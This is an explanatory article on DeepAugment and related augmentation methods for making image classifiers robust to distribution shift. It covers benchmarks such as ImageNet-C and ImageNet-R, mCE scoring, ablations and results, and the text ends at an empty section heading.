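# Network-perturbation augmentation for image robustness: DeepAugment, random networks and adversarial image-to-image distortion

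## Distribution shift, image-to-image networks and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "lighthouse" or "strawberry". Developers usually train it on ordinary photographs, but in use it also receives blurred, noisy or heavily compressed photographs, and sometimes other kinds of pictures, such as cartoons and embroidery. A difference between a model's training images and those it receives in use is called a *distribution shift*. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, defines robustness as "the preservation of functionality under changing conditions", and by that definition standard classifiers are not very robust. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, put the error of then-modern classifiers at 22% on the usual ImageNet test photographs and 64% on corrupted copies of them. ImageNet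 is a collection of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes.

Adding blurred images to the training set is only a limited remedy for blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on one kind of blur did not carry over to other kinds. It is also impossible to list in advance every change that a deployed classifier will meet. The training distortions therefore have to be varied enough that the classifier cannot memorise them. *Network-perturbation augmentation* produces varied distortions by passing clean training images through a second neural network with disturbed or random weights or activations. The classifier then trains on the outputs.

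### Handcrafted transforms and style transfer

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of training images while keeping their labels. Random cropping and mirroring are common examples. Both are *handcrafted transforms*, operations that a person specifies.

AugMix is the most relevant handcrafted method here. It chains together one to three operations drawn at random from a fixed list, such as rotating, shifting and posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels). By default it runs three chains on the same image, averages the results with random weights, and blends that average with the original in a random proportion. The blending matters because a long chain alone soon makes an image unrecognisable. AugMix also adds a term to the training loss that penalises the classifier for giving different predictions on the original image and two augmented versions of it.

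In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a style-transfer network to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. This replaces the object's natural texture but mostly preserves its outline. The network works as designed, and the variety comes from the paintings. Network-perturbation augmentation uses no paintings and instead gets its variety by perturbing the network.

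### Image-to-image networks

An *image-to-image network* takes an image and returns an image. One example is an autoencoder, whose first half compresses the image into a code and whose second half rebuilds the image from that code. Another is a super-resolution network, which returns a larger, sharper version of a small image. Both learn during training to preserve what the image shows.

Disturbing the weights, the numbers a network learned in training, degrades this reproduction. For example, a network with a single filter can copy each pixel by using a weight of 1 on the pixel itself and 0 on its neighbours. If the weight on the right-hand neighbour rises to 0.3, the output is the same picture overlaid with a faint copy shifted one pixel to the side. If the central weight falls to 0.8, the picture darkens. In both cases the object stays where it was, because every output pixel still depends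 on the input around the same spot. Real networks stack many layers of such filters with non-linear steps between them, so a disturbance can produce colour casts, streaks and surface patterns that nobody would have thought to program, and the effect can differ from one image to the next.

The distortions also depend on which network is used. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, perturbed the weights of two such networks and got colour shifts from both. The super-resolution network, EDSR, preserved fine detail, while the compressive autoencoder, CAE, lost it and added grid-like artefacts, which they attribute to the upsampling layers in the second half of the autoencoder.

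However, perturbing the weights can destroy the object in the image. In the toy network, a central weight of 0 produces a black picture, and Calian and colleagues note that a large enough change to a real network's weights removes everything a classifier could use. Every method of this kind therefore needs a way to limit the perturbation, or at least to make bad cases rare.

### Three test sets and one awkward score

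ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built, is the main test of whether such training works. It applies 15 synthetic corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs. They fall into four groups:

- noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse)
- blur (defocus, glass, motion, zoom)
- weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness)
- digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression)

The benchmark applies each of its 15 corruptions to 50,000 photographs at five severities, which makes 3.75 million test images. Its rules discourage training on these corruptions because it is meant to measure how well a classifier handles changes that were not in its training data. AugMix therefore leaves out operations such as contrast and brightness changes, which would overlap with the test.

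CIFAR-10-C applies the same design to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, with 10,000 test images.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected ImageNet-R for *The Many Faces of Robustness*. It contains 30,000 paintings, sculptures, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, with no synthetic corruption. They searched mainly on Flickr, paid annotators to pick out the correct images, and had graduate students check the result. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to exclude paintings and drawings, so a classifier trained on ImageNet has seen few of them. The score is the raw error rate, and the baseline is the error rate on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. A ResNet-50, the standard 50-layer test network in this literature, misclassifies 7.9% of the photographs and 63.9% of the renditions.

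Scores on ImageNet-C need more care. Some corruptions are simply harder than others, and a plain average would let the hard ones dominate. The benchmark therefore divides a classifier's error by that of AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Its corruption error, and the *mean corruption error* (mCE) over all 15 corruptions, are then

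$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c ,$$

usually multiplied by 100. Lower is better. The division gives the corruptions roughly similar weight in the total, as *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) explains. A corruption error above 100 means a result worse than AlexNet's, Basart notes, so the number cannot be a percentage of images.

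Here is the calculation for two corruptions. The AlexNet errors are the published ones, and the ResNet-50 errors follow from its published ratios.

| | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, average error over five severities | 88.6% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-50, average error over five severities | about 71% | about 32% | about 51.5% |
| ResNet-50 divided by AlexNet, times 100 | 80 | 57 | 68.5 |

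The same classifier on the same images scores 51.5 or 68.5, depending on the formula. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has a plain error of about 61% and an mCE of 76.7. The division also changes how much an improvement counts. Cutting the brightness error by ten percentage points lowers the corruption error for brightness by about 18, while the same cut for Gaussian noise lowers its corruption error by only about 11.

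Researchers skip the division on CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and colleagues report a plain average error in the AugMix paper, and Calian and colleagues do the same but call it mCE. The 10.90% that Calian and colleagues report for AugMix therefore means that the classifier mislabels about 11 in 100 corrupted images. AugMix's mCE of 68.4 on ImageNet-C does include the division, so it is not the percentage of images mislabeled. Comparing the two figures doesn't show which task the method handles better. Removing the division wouldn't make them comparable either, because choosing among ten classes is much easier than choosing among a thousand.

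ImageNet-C baselines differ between papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50, while the AugMix paper reports 80.6 for its own ResNet-50, although both networks have a clean error of 23.9%. Differences in image preparation may be part of the reason, since *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) mentions that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for this test. It is safest to judge a gain against the baseline in the same paper.

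mCE also needs to be read with caution because it falls when a classifier becomes more accurate on all images, clean or corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative version, which subtracts each classifier's clean error from its error on corrupted images before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on this measure. It makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images than AlexNet does, but it loses slightly more accuracy when images are corrupted.

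Handcrafted augmentation methods are a fairly strong baseline. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, standard training gave an error of 26.9%. Random chains of operations alone cut this to 17.0%, mixing the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term brought it to 11.2%. Most of this improvement came from variety alone, which is encouraging for efforts to get more variety from a neural network.

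Style transfer improved robustness to corruptions less than AugMix did, and it slightly lowered clean accuracy. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on both photographs and stylized images, its mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7 to 69.3, and its accuracy on clean photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.6%. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues compared both methods with a baseline mCE of 80.6. Style transfer reduced it to 73.3 and AugMix to 68.4. On ImageNet-R, AugMix reduces the error from 63.9% to 58.9%, and style transfer reduces it to 58.5%.

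### Adversarial training

An mCE describes average performance on corruptions that nobody tailored to the classifier. Research on adversarial examples asks about the worst case: among all sufficiently small changes to an image, is there one that makes this particular classifier fail? Adversarial training builds that question into the learning process. For each training image it first looks for the permitted change that hurts the classifier most, and then adjusts the classifier to get the changed image right. In symbols, it looks for classifier weights $\theta$ that solve

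$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\delta$ the change to the pixels, $\epsilon$ the limit on its size, and $L$ the loss of the classifier $f_\theta$.

Projected gradient ascent is the usual way to find a damaging change. The program uses the gradient to work out how to alter each pixel value so that the loss rises fastest, then takes a small step in that direction. If the accumulated change exceeds the limit, the program replaces it with the nearest allowed change (the "projection") before taking another step. A handful of steps usually finds a damaging change, though not necessarily the worst one. The program repeats this process each time an image comes up in training, which, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, usually makes training take about ten times as long.

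Worst-case training on pixels does not produce general robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a classifier trained against changes of at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel value. It misclassified 68.6% of ImageNet-R, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50, and 25.1% of ordinary photographs of the same classes, compared with 7.9%. Tiny changes to individual pixels do not resemble the difference between a photograph and a woodcut. A worst-case search might do better over larger changes that still leave the object recognisable, and an image-to-image network is one possible source of such changes.

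### The texture-bias hypothesis, and a short chronology

Much of this work started from the texture-bias hypothesis about why classifiers fail. It holds that convolutional networks (such as ResNet-50, built from small filters that slide across the image) recognise objects mainly by surface texture, whereas people rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues showed a ResNet-50 and human observers images in which the two cues conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, 77.9% of the network's followed texture, while 95.9% of the humans' followed shape. If the hypothesis is right, training on images with scrambled textures should push a classifier towards shape and so make it more robust.

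The hypothesis is now in some doubt. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the cat-and-elephant pictures spread the texture over the background as well, which gives that cue an advantage. They instead removed one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. These results weaken the explanation given for the robustness gains from stylized images, and for any method that borrows that explanation, but the measured gains still stand.

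Geirhos and colleagues released their style-transfer work in November 2018 and published it at a conference in 2019. In 2019 and 2020, researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, put a randomly initialised layer in front of an agent's network so that the agent would see the same scene in varying colours and textures. DeepAugment appeared in June 2020, alongside ImageNet-R, and applied random, hand-designed disturbances to the weights and activations of EDSR and CAE. In April 2021, AdversarialAugment (AdA) made the disturbances adversarial by searching for the weight change that made the classifier perform worst on each image.

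## How DeepAugment makes distorted copies of a training set

DeepAugment makes two distorted copies of an ordinary training set, one with EDSR and one with CAE. Like AugMix, it draws operations at random from a fixed list, but it applies them inside the network while the image passes through. Some operations change the network's weights, and others change its *activations*, the intermediate values it computes from a particular image.

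### From pretrained network to saved image

Hendrycks and colleagues give the procedure as pseudocode in the supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness*. Together with their description in prose, it comes to these steps:

1. Load the pretrained weights of EDSR or CAE.
2. Draw a random subset of the weight operations and apply them one after another.
3. Draw a random subset of the activation operations, then pass one image through the network and apply them at several layers along the way.
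4. Save the output under the original image's label.
5. Before the next image, go back to step 1 with probability 0.05. Otherwise keep the current weights and go to step 3.
6. After the last image, do the same with the other network.
7. Train the classifier on the clean images and both distorted copies.

Every redraw starts from the clean weights, so damage does not accumulate. If each redraw instead distorted the previous draw's weights, the network would probably end up unable to reproduce any image.

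The pseudocode names only a few of the weight operations. Calian and colleagues count 17 hand-defined ones for EDSR and 9 for CAE. The main kinds are:

- zeroing weights, which removes a filter's contribution
- negating them, which reverses the contribution, so that a filter that brightened one side of an edge now darkens it
- flipping or transposing a filter, which can make one that responded to vertical edges respond to horizontal ones
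- scaling, which strengthens or weakens a filter
- convolving the weights with a random filter, which mixes each weight with its neighbours in random proportions

The activation operations work on the signal between layers. One negates values under a random mask, and another flips the signal. A third applies an extra GELU activation function, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. In their August 2020 version, Hendrycks and colleagues also listed dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. Calian and colleagues mention operations that shuffle or rescale random dimensions of the signal. The pseudocode draws a new set of activation operations for every image, so two images can pass through the same weights and receive different distortions.

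With a redraw probability of 0.05, one set of weights serves 20 images on average, so each network goes through about 64,000 sets to distort ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images. Hendrycks and colleagues call this value arbitrary, but a much smaller one could cause problems. ImageNet's training images are usually stored in one folder per class, with nearly 1,300 in each. A program that works through the folders in order uses about 64 sets of weights per class, which should be enough. If it redrew only once in 2,000 images, many classes would get a single set, and the classifier could learn to recognise the distortion instead of the object.

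Finally, Hendrycks and colleagues train the classifier on the clean and distorted images together. Each photograph then has three versions, one clean and two distorted, so if training draws evenly from them, two thirds of the images the classifier sees are distorted. The classifier sees the same distorted copies in every pass through the data, apart from any random cropping and mirroring. The variety comes from distorting different photographs in different ways.

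The pseudocode is not enough to reproduce the method exactly, because both lists of operations end in an ellipsis and it doesn't specify which layers each operation affects or how strongly. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to their full code for such details. Hendrycks (2020), in *ImageNet-R(endition) and DeepAugment (ICCV 2021)*, provides that code, along with the weights of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and of two classifiers trained with DeepAugment and AugMix together. Scoring the released ResNet-50 first helps anyone who reimplements the method tell errors in the test set-up from errors in the distortions.

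The repository last changed in July 2021, so the code may need adapting to current software. *EasyRobust* (2025) presents a newer PyTorch library for robustness research that lists DeepAugment among its augmentations. *ImageNet_CAE_preprocessed_part2* (2026) is a public upload of ImageNet images already processed in this way. Using it saves the processing, but the user has to accept whatever distortions the uploader sampled.

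### A four-pixel example

A single row of pixels is enough to show what these operations do. The example here is invented and far simpler than either real network. The row has brightness values 10, 10, 200, 200, so there is an edge in the middle between a dark area and a bright one. The network has one filter with weights (−0.25, 0.5, −0.25), and it returns the input plus the filter's output. At the second pixel, the filter's output is

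$$-0.25 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 10 - 0.25 \times 200 = -47.5,$$

and adding the input value of 10 gives −37.5. At the third pixel the filter's output is +47.5, which gives 247.5. The outer pixels stay as they were, provided that the program repeats the end values beyond the row. The dark side of the edge is now darker and the bright side brighter, so the undisturbed network sharpens the picture.

| What happens to the network | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Effect |
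|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −37.5 | 247.5 | 200 | sharpened edge |
| Filter negated | 10 | 57.5 | 152.5 | 200 | smoothed edge |
| Filter zeroed | 10 | 10 | 200 | 200 | input unchanged |
| Filter multiplied by −4 | 10 | 200 | 10 | 200 | stripes |
| Filter output negated at pixel 2 only | 10 | 57.5 | 247.5 | 200 | dark side lightened, bright side sharpened |
| GELU applied to the filter output | 10 | 10 | 247.5 | 200 | bright side sharpened only |

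Negating the filter turns a sharpening network into a smoothing one. The step between the two middle pixels is 190 in the input, 285 after sharpening and 95 after smoothing, but the edge stays in the same place. An object with smoothed edges would look softer but still be easy to recognise.

Multiplying the filter by −4 also reverses its sign, but the result is a row of stripes with no trace of the original edge. Whether the content survives therefore depends on the kind of operation, its strength and the picture. For example, none of the changes in the table would affect a row of four equal pixels.

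The operations in the last two rows of the table change activations. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so negating it affects every edge in the picture. A mask on the activations can affect only part of the picture, which gives the method a second source of variety.

The −37.5 in the first row also poses a practical problem, because an ordinary image file stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The program should clip such values to the nearest end of the range. A careless conversion can instead wrap −37.5 round to about 219, which leaves bright specks along dark edges. The classifier would then train on these saving errors along with the intended distortions.

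### Why the object usually survives

Hendrycks and colleagues state that DeepAugment's outputs preserve semantics, meaning they still show the same object. They support this with sample images but do not report how many outputs fail. The design of the two networks suggests why the claim should usually hold, but the explanation that follows is an inference that they did not test.

EDSR is a residual network. Each of its residual blocks computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, much as the toy network adds the filter's output to the pixels. If an operation zeroes or negates the weights inside one block, only the correction changes, and the input still reaches the next block. In a layer without such a bypass, zeroing all the weights would wipe out the signal. This may be one reason why the choice of layers matters.

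CAE passes the whole image through a compressed code, so no intact copy bypasses the distortion. The object probably survives because each patch of the code describes the same region of the image that the decoder rebuilds from it, so a disturbance can spoil that region's colours and fine detail without moving it. Calian and colleagues saw a loss of fine detail with CAE but not with EDSR, which fits this account. However, their perturbations came from an adversarial search with a size limit, so this is only indirect evidence about DeepAugment's random operations.

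The same property limits what a classifier can learn from DeepAugment images. Calian and colleagues point out that most image-to-image networks are poorly suited to global transformations, such as rotating the whole picture. The images therefore include many changes of colour and texture, but probably few changes of viewpoint or position.

### What EDSR and CAE each contribute

Hendrycks and colleagues call their choice of networks arbitrary. They used two to show that the approach works with different architectures. In an ablation to measure what each contributes, they trained a ResNet-50 on the clean images plus the EDSR copy, on the clean images plus the CAE copy, and on all three sets.

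| Training images | Clean error on ImageNet | mCE on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 23.9% | 76.7 | 63.9% |
| Clean + EDSR copy | 23.5% | 64.0 | 60.3% |
| Clean + CAE copy | 23.2% | 67.0 | 58.5% |
| Clean + both copies | 23.3% | 60.4 | 57.8% |

Either network alone gives most of the gain. EDSR helps more on the synthetic corruptions, and CAE more on the artistic renditions.

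Most of EDSR's lead on ImageNet-C comes from two corruptions. Its corruption error is 46 for pixelation and 67 for JPEG compression, compared with 63 and 78 for CAE. On JPEG compression, CAE is slightly worse than the classifier trained only on clean images, which has an error of 77. CAE does a little better than EDSR on fog (60 against 64) and brightness (52 against 55). A super-resolution network works on low-resolution detail, so disturbing it may produce flaws that resemble pixelation, although Hendrycks and colleagues did not test this. CAE's advantage on renditions could come from its loss of fine detail, since cartoons and woodcuts also lack photographic texture, but this is also a guess.

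Using both copies helps most against noise. The corruption errors for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise are 56, 57 and 54 with EDSR and 58, 60 and 62 with CAE. With both, they fall to 49, 50 and 47. This may be because the two networks complement each other, or simply because the classifier trained on both copies had twice as many distorted images. The ablation can't separate these explanations because it has no condition with two different EDSR copies.

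On ImageNet-R, adding the second network lowers the error only slightly, from 58.5% with CAE alone to 57.8% with both, a difference of about 200 images out of 30,000. Hendrycks and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so it is unclear whether the difference would remain if they retrained the classifiers. The improvement of about six points over clean training is much harder to attribute to chance.

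The classifier's error on clean photographs fell slightly in all three cases, which is rough evidence that the distortions did not destroy a large share of the objects. If they had, many training pictures would not have matched their labels, and accuracy on ordinary photographs would probably have suffered. A smaller share of the images could still have been ruined, because the classifier also trained on every clean photograph and could have learned from those.

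The ablation removes networks rather than individual operations, so it cannot show which of EDSR's 17 operations help or whether some do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they did not choose the modifications carefully, and they take the result as evidence for mixing many different operations without tuning. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to use a slightly different list of operations.

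### How the procedure goes wrong

The most obvious failure is an output that no longer shows the object. The pseudocode does not check images before saving them, so a black rectangle can enter the training set labeled "lighthouse". A bad set of weights can also ruin many images in a row, because each set is used for about 20 images on average, and roughly one set in twenty is used for more than 60.

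A contact sheet is the quickest way to find out how often the distortion ruins an image. It shows one clean photograph next to, say, 100 outputs, each made with freshly drawn weights. If the object is unrecognizable to a person in more than a few outputs, some operation is too strong. The program should record which operations it applied to each file, so that an operation shared by most of the ruined images can be weakened or dropped. A second sheet with many different photographs is also useful, because a distortion that spares a large, high-contrast lighthouse may erase a grey bird on a grey branch.

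Two sets of 1.28 million images are too many to inspect by eye, but a user can choose which ones to check with a similarity score. Calian and colleagues use *structural similarity* (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images, to guard against severe distortions in their own method. DeepAugment's pseudocode has no such guard, but a user can compute SSIM afterwards and inspect the lowest-scoring outputs. Deleting everything below a threshold would be a mistake, because some low-scoring images, such as a lighthouse in inverted colours, are still recognisable. The highest-scoring outputs are also worth inspecting, because images almost identical to the originals add little variety, and a large number of them may mean that the program never loaded the distorted weights.

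Distorting images in batches to save time also causes a problem, because all images in a batch pass through the same weights. Hendrycks and colleagues fed images to EDSR and CAE one at a time, and they warn that processing a whole batch together would give every image the same augmentation. If this happened during training, each update of the classifier would depend on a single distortion, so they save the distorted images in advance. Their later variant with untrained networks, Noise2Net, avoids the problem by giving each image in a batch its own filters.

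Saving the distorted images before training makes shared weights less harmful. The training program shuffles the data, which scatters the 20 or so images that share a set of weights, so an ordinary training batch contains many different distortions. Small batches might be acceptable when making the saved copies, as long as the distortion program draws activation operations separately for each image. Sharing is easy to spot on a contact sheet of consecutive outputs. If 100 neighbouring images all have the same green cast and diagonal streaks, the distortion program is not redrawing its random distortions often enough.

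The last difficulty is that the operations are specific to particular networks. The overall procedure works with any image-to-image network, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that details such as the choice of layers may change with the architecture. Some operations don't fit every layer. For example, swapping a layer's input and output channels works without further changes only if the layer has the same number of each, and the first layer of a network often turns three colour channels into 64 or more. Other operations fit but have a different effect. Zeroing, for instance, has a different effect in a network without a bypass.

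Moving DeepAugment to a new network therefore means writing and checking a new list of operations, and Calian and colleagues criticize the method for requiring such detailed knowledge of the network. Their example is a network with a single layer that rotates or shifts the whole image. Such a network could supply the global changes that EDSR and CAE handle poorly, but someone would first have to define sensible disturbances for its weights by hand. The practical test is to make a separate contact sheet for each operation, which shows whether the operation does nothing in the new network or destroys the image before anyone trains a classifier on the results.

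## What training on DeepAugment images gains and where it gains nothing

Earlier papers had reached conflicting conclusions about how to handle distribution shift, so Hendrycks and colleagues compared several proposed remedies on several test sets. They tested DeepAugment, larger networks, pretraining on more data, self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of an image) and older augmentations such as AugMix and style transfer. DeepAugment reduced errors on artistic renditions, synthetic corruptions and blurry photographs. It did little for clothing photographs or for pictures selected to be hard, and it made a storefront classifier worse.

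### Renditions, corruptions and real blur

The main experiments use a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Every column in the table except mCE is an error rate, and lower is better throughout.

| Classifier | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R | Real Blurry Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 63.9% | 58.7% |
| + style transfer | 25.4% | 69.3 | 58.5% | 56.7% |
| + AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 58.9% | 54.4% |
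| + DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| + pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 22.4% | 65.8 | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-152, no special augmentation | 21.7% | 69.3 | 58.7% | 54.3% |

DeepAugment's gain of about six points on ImageNet-R amounts to some 1,800 images. Its lead over style transfer is only 0.7 points, though, and a ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters as a ResNet-50, comes within a point of it. ImageNet-C separates the methods more clearly. There DeepAugment's mCE is almost five points below AugMix's and nine below those of style transfer and the larger network. (AugMix's mCE is lower here than in its own paper, but so is the baseline.)

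DeepAugment and AugMix work best together. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment alone lowers error by 6.1 points and AugMix alone by 5.0, while the two together lower it by 10.7, nearly the sum. On ImageNet-C, they lower mCE by 23.1 points together, compared with 16.3 and 11.4 separately. The two methods therefore seem to correct mostly different mistakes. However, their combined clean error is 24.2%, slightly higher than the plain ResNet-50's and 1.7 points higher than with AugMix alone.

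The individual corruption errors in the supplement by Hendrycks and colleagues show where the two methods differ:

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | + AugMix | + DeepAugment | + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 67 | 49 | 46 |
| Shot noise | 82 | 66 | 50 | 45 |
| Impulse noise | 83 | 68 | 47 | 44 |
| Defocus blur | 75 | 64 | 59 | 50 |
| Glass blur | 89 | 79 | 73 | 64 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 59 | 65 | 50 |
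| Zoom blur | 80 | 64 | 76 | 61 |
| Snow | 78 | 69 | 64 | 58 |
| Frost | 75 | 68 | 60 | 57 |
| Fog | 66 | 65 | 58 | 54 |
| Brightness | 57 | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Contrast | 71 | 57 | 61 | 48 |
| Elastic distortion | 85 | 74 | 76 | 71 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 60 | 48 | 43 |
| JPEG compression | 77 | 66 | 67 | 61 |

DeepAugment improves all 15 results, but very unevenly. The three kinds of noise and pixelation account for just over half of the total gain. The error on Gaussian noise falls from 80 to 49 and on pixelation from 77 to 48, but on zoom blur it only falls from 80 to 76. DeepAugment should therefore help more with grainy pictures than with pictures blurred by camera movement during the exposure.

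AugMix fills much of this gap. Adding it to DeepAugment lowers the corruption error by 15 points each for motion blur and zoom blur and by 13 for contrast, but by only 3 to 5 for the noise corruptions. One likely reason it helps with blur is that it averages several shifted and rotated copies of a picture, which smears the edges.

All of these corruptions are synthetic, but DeepAugment also helps on photographs that really are blurred. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 of these, called Real Blurry Images, by searching Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". On this set, DeepAugment lowers the error from 58.7% to 54.2%, and adding AugMix lowers it to 51.7%, the best result of any method they tried.

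The gain on real blur is much smaller than on synthetic blur, however. On average across ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs, the plain ResNet-50 misclassifies 65% of images, DeepAugment 55% and the combination 45%. The combination's improvement is therefore 20 points on synthetic blur but 7 points on real blur. ImageNet-C results correctly indicate that the training helps on real blur, but they are a poor guide to how much.

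With 1,000 images, each error rate also has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so DeepAugment, AugMix, ImageNet-21K pretraining and the ResNet-152 are effectively tied on real blur. The combination's seven-point gain over the plain ResNet-50 is too large for the choice of photographs to explain.

### The comparison with 1,000 times more data

Hendrycks and colleagues write in their abstract that their method "outperforms models pretrained with 1000× more labeled data". The comparison is between two versions of ResNeXt-101, a network with 88 million parameters. One was pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures, with their hashtags as labels, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The other was trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, without the Instagram pictures.

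| ResNeXt-101 | Clean error | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 20.7% | 66.7 | 57.5% | 10.2% |
| + Instagram pretraining | 17.8% | 51.7 | 24.2% | 45.4% |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1% | 44.5 | 47.9% | 11.5% |

The claim holds on ImageNet-C. The augmented network has lower error than the Instagram network on 13 of the 15 corruptions, all except fog and brightness. This is impressive because the Instagram network is clearly more accurate on clean photographs. But the claim depends on the architecture. A ResNet-50 with both augmentations has an mCE of 53.6, slightly worse than the Instagram network's 51.7.

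The claim fails by a wide margin on ImageNet-R, where the augmented network misclassifies 47.9% of the renditions and the Instagram network 24.2%. In the supplement, Hendrycks and colleagues reply that Instagram, unlike ImageNet, contains many artistic renditions. The Instagram network may have trained on pictures much like the test set, so ImageNet-R would hardly be a distribution shift for it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that more controlled pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, lowered a ResNet-50's error only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

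This objection is reasonable if the question is whether more data makes a classifier robust to things it has never encountered. But the Instagram collection is also about 70 times larger than ImageNet-21K, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the renditions from that of size. As Hendrycks and colleagues concede, checking would require examining the training images, which outsiders cannot do.

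For someone who only needs to classify cartoons, the source of the robustness doesn't matter, and the Instagram network makes about half as many mistakes. It also leads by 45.4% to 11.5% in accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult images, and renditions in its training data are unlikely to explain that lead. The abstract's claim is best read as applying to ImageNet-C.

### Storefronts, clothes and selected hard images

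Many datasets change several things at once, such as the camera and the country, which makes it hard to tell what a method has helped with. Hendrycks and colleagues designed StreetView StoreFronts to avoid this. A classifier sorts cropped Google StreetView pictures of shops into 20 types of business, such as bakery or car wash. The 200,000 training images were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. One test set of 10,000 images matches these conditions, and four others of the same size each change one of them: an older camera, 2017, 2018, or France.

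Hendrycks and colleagues summarise the result by writing that augmentation "hardly helps", which is generous to DeepAugment. It raised the error on all five test sets:

- from 27.2% to 30.5% on images that match the training conditions
- from 28.6% to 31.2% with the older camera
- from 27.7% to 30.2% for 2017
- from 28.3% to 31.3% for 2018
- from 56.7% to 59.1% for France

Each set has 10,000 images, so increases of this size are unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of test images, although a second training run would make the result more certain. Style transfer raised the error by about as much. AugMix lowered the error on every set, but by at most 1.3 points.

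France is the most informative of these tests because the French images doubled the plain ResNet-50's error, while the older camera and the earlier years barely affected it and so left little for any method to repair. Hendrycks and colleagues note that French shops and buildings look noticeably unlike North American ones, and changing the colours and surface of a North American building does not make it look French. They could not check whether pretraining or a larger network would have done better, because they could keep each copy of the dataset for only 30 days and tested only augmentations.

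The clothing test, DeepFashion Remixed, varies how garments are photographed. The 48,000 training images show garments at a medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back, and without zoom. Eight test sets change the size, the amount hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. Because a picture can contain several garments, the score is *mean average precision*, which is higher when the classifier ranks the garments that are present above those that are absent. A perfect score is 100.

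DeepAugment raised the average score on the eight shifted sets from 55.1 to 56.3. It also raised the score on unshifted images from 77.6 to 79.7, so the gap between the two grew slightly. Results varied across the shifted sets. The score rose from 50.5 to 54.6 on pictures of clothes that nobody is wearing, but fell from 39.4 to 38.3 on small garments. AugMix and style transfer did a little better than DeepAugment on average. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method gained more on the shifted images than its score on unshifted images would predict. DeepAugment may still be worth using for such a task to improve the classifier in general, rather than its robustness to these shifts in particular.

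DeepAugment improves accuracy on ImageNet-A only slightly. The dataset consists of web images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so an ordinary ResNet-50 is bound to score close to zero. It gets 2.2% right, compared with 3.5% for DeepAugment and 3.9% for DeepAugment with AugMix. Even this small rise is hard to interpret, because a network will get a few of these images right merely by making somewhat different mistakes. A ResNet-152 reaches 6.1% and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K reaches 11.4%, so larger networks and more data help considerably more here.

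### Does robustness to synthetic changes carry over to natural ones?

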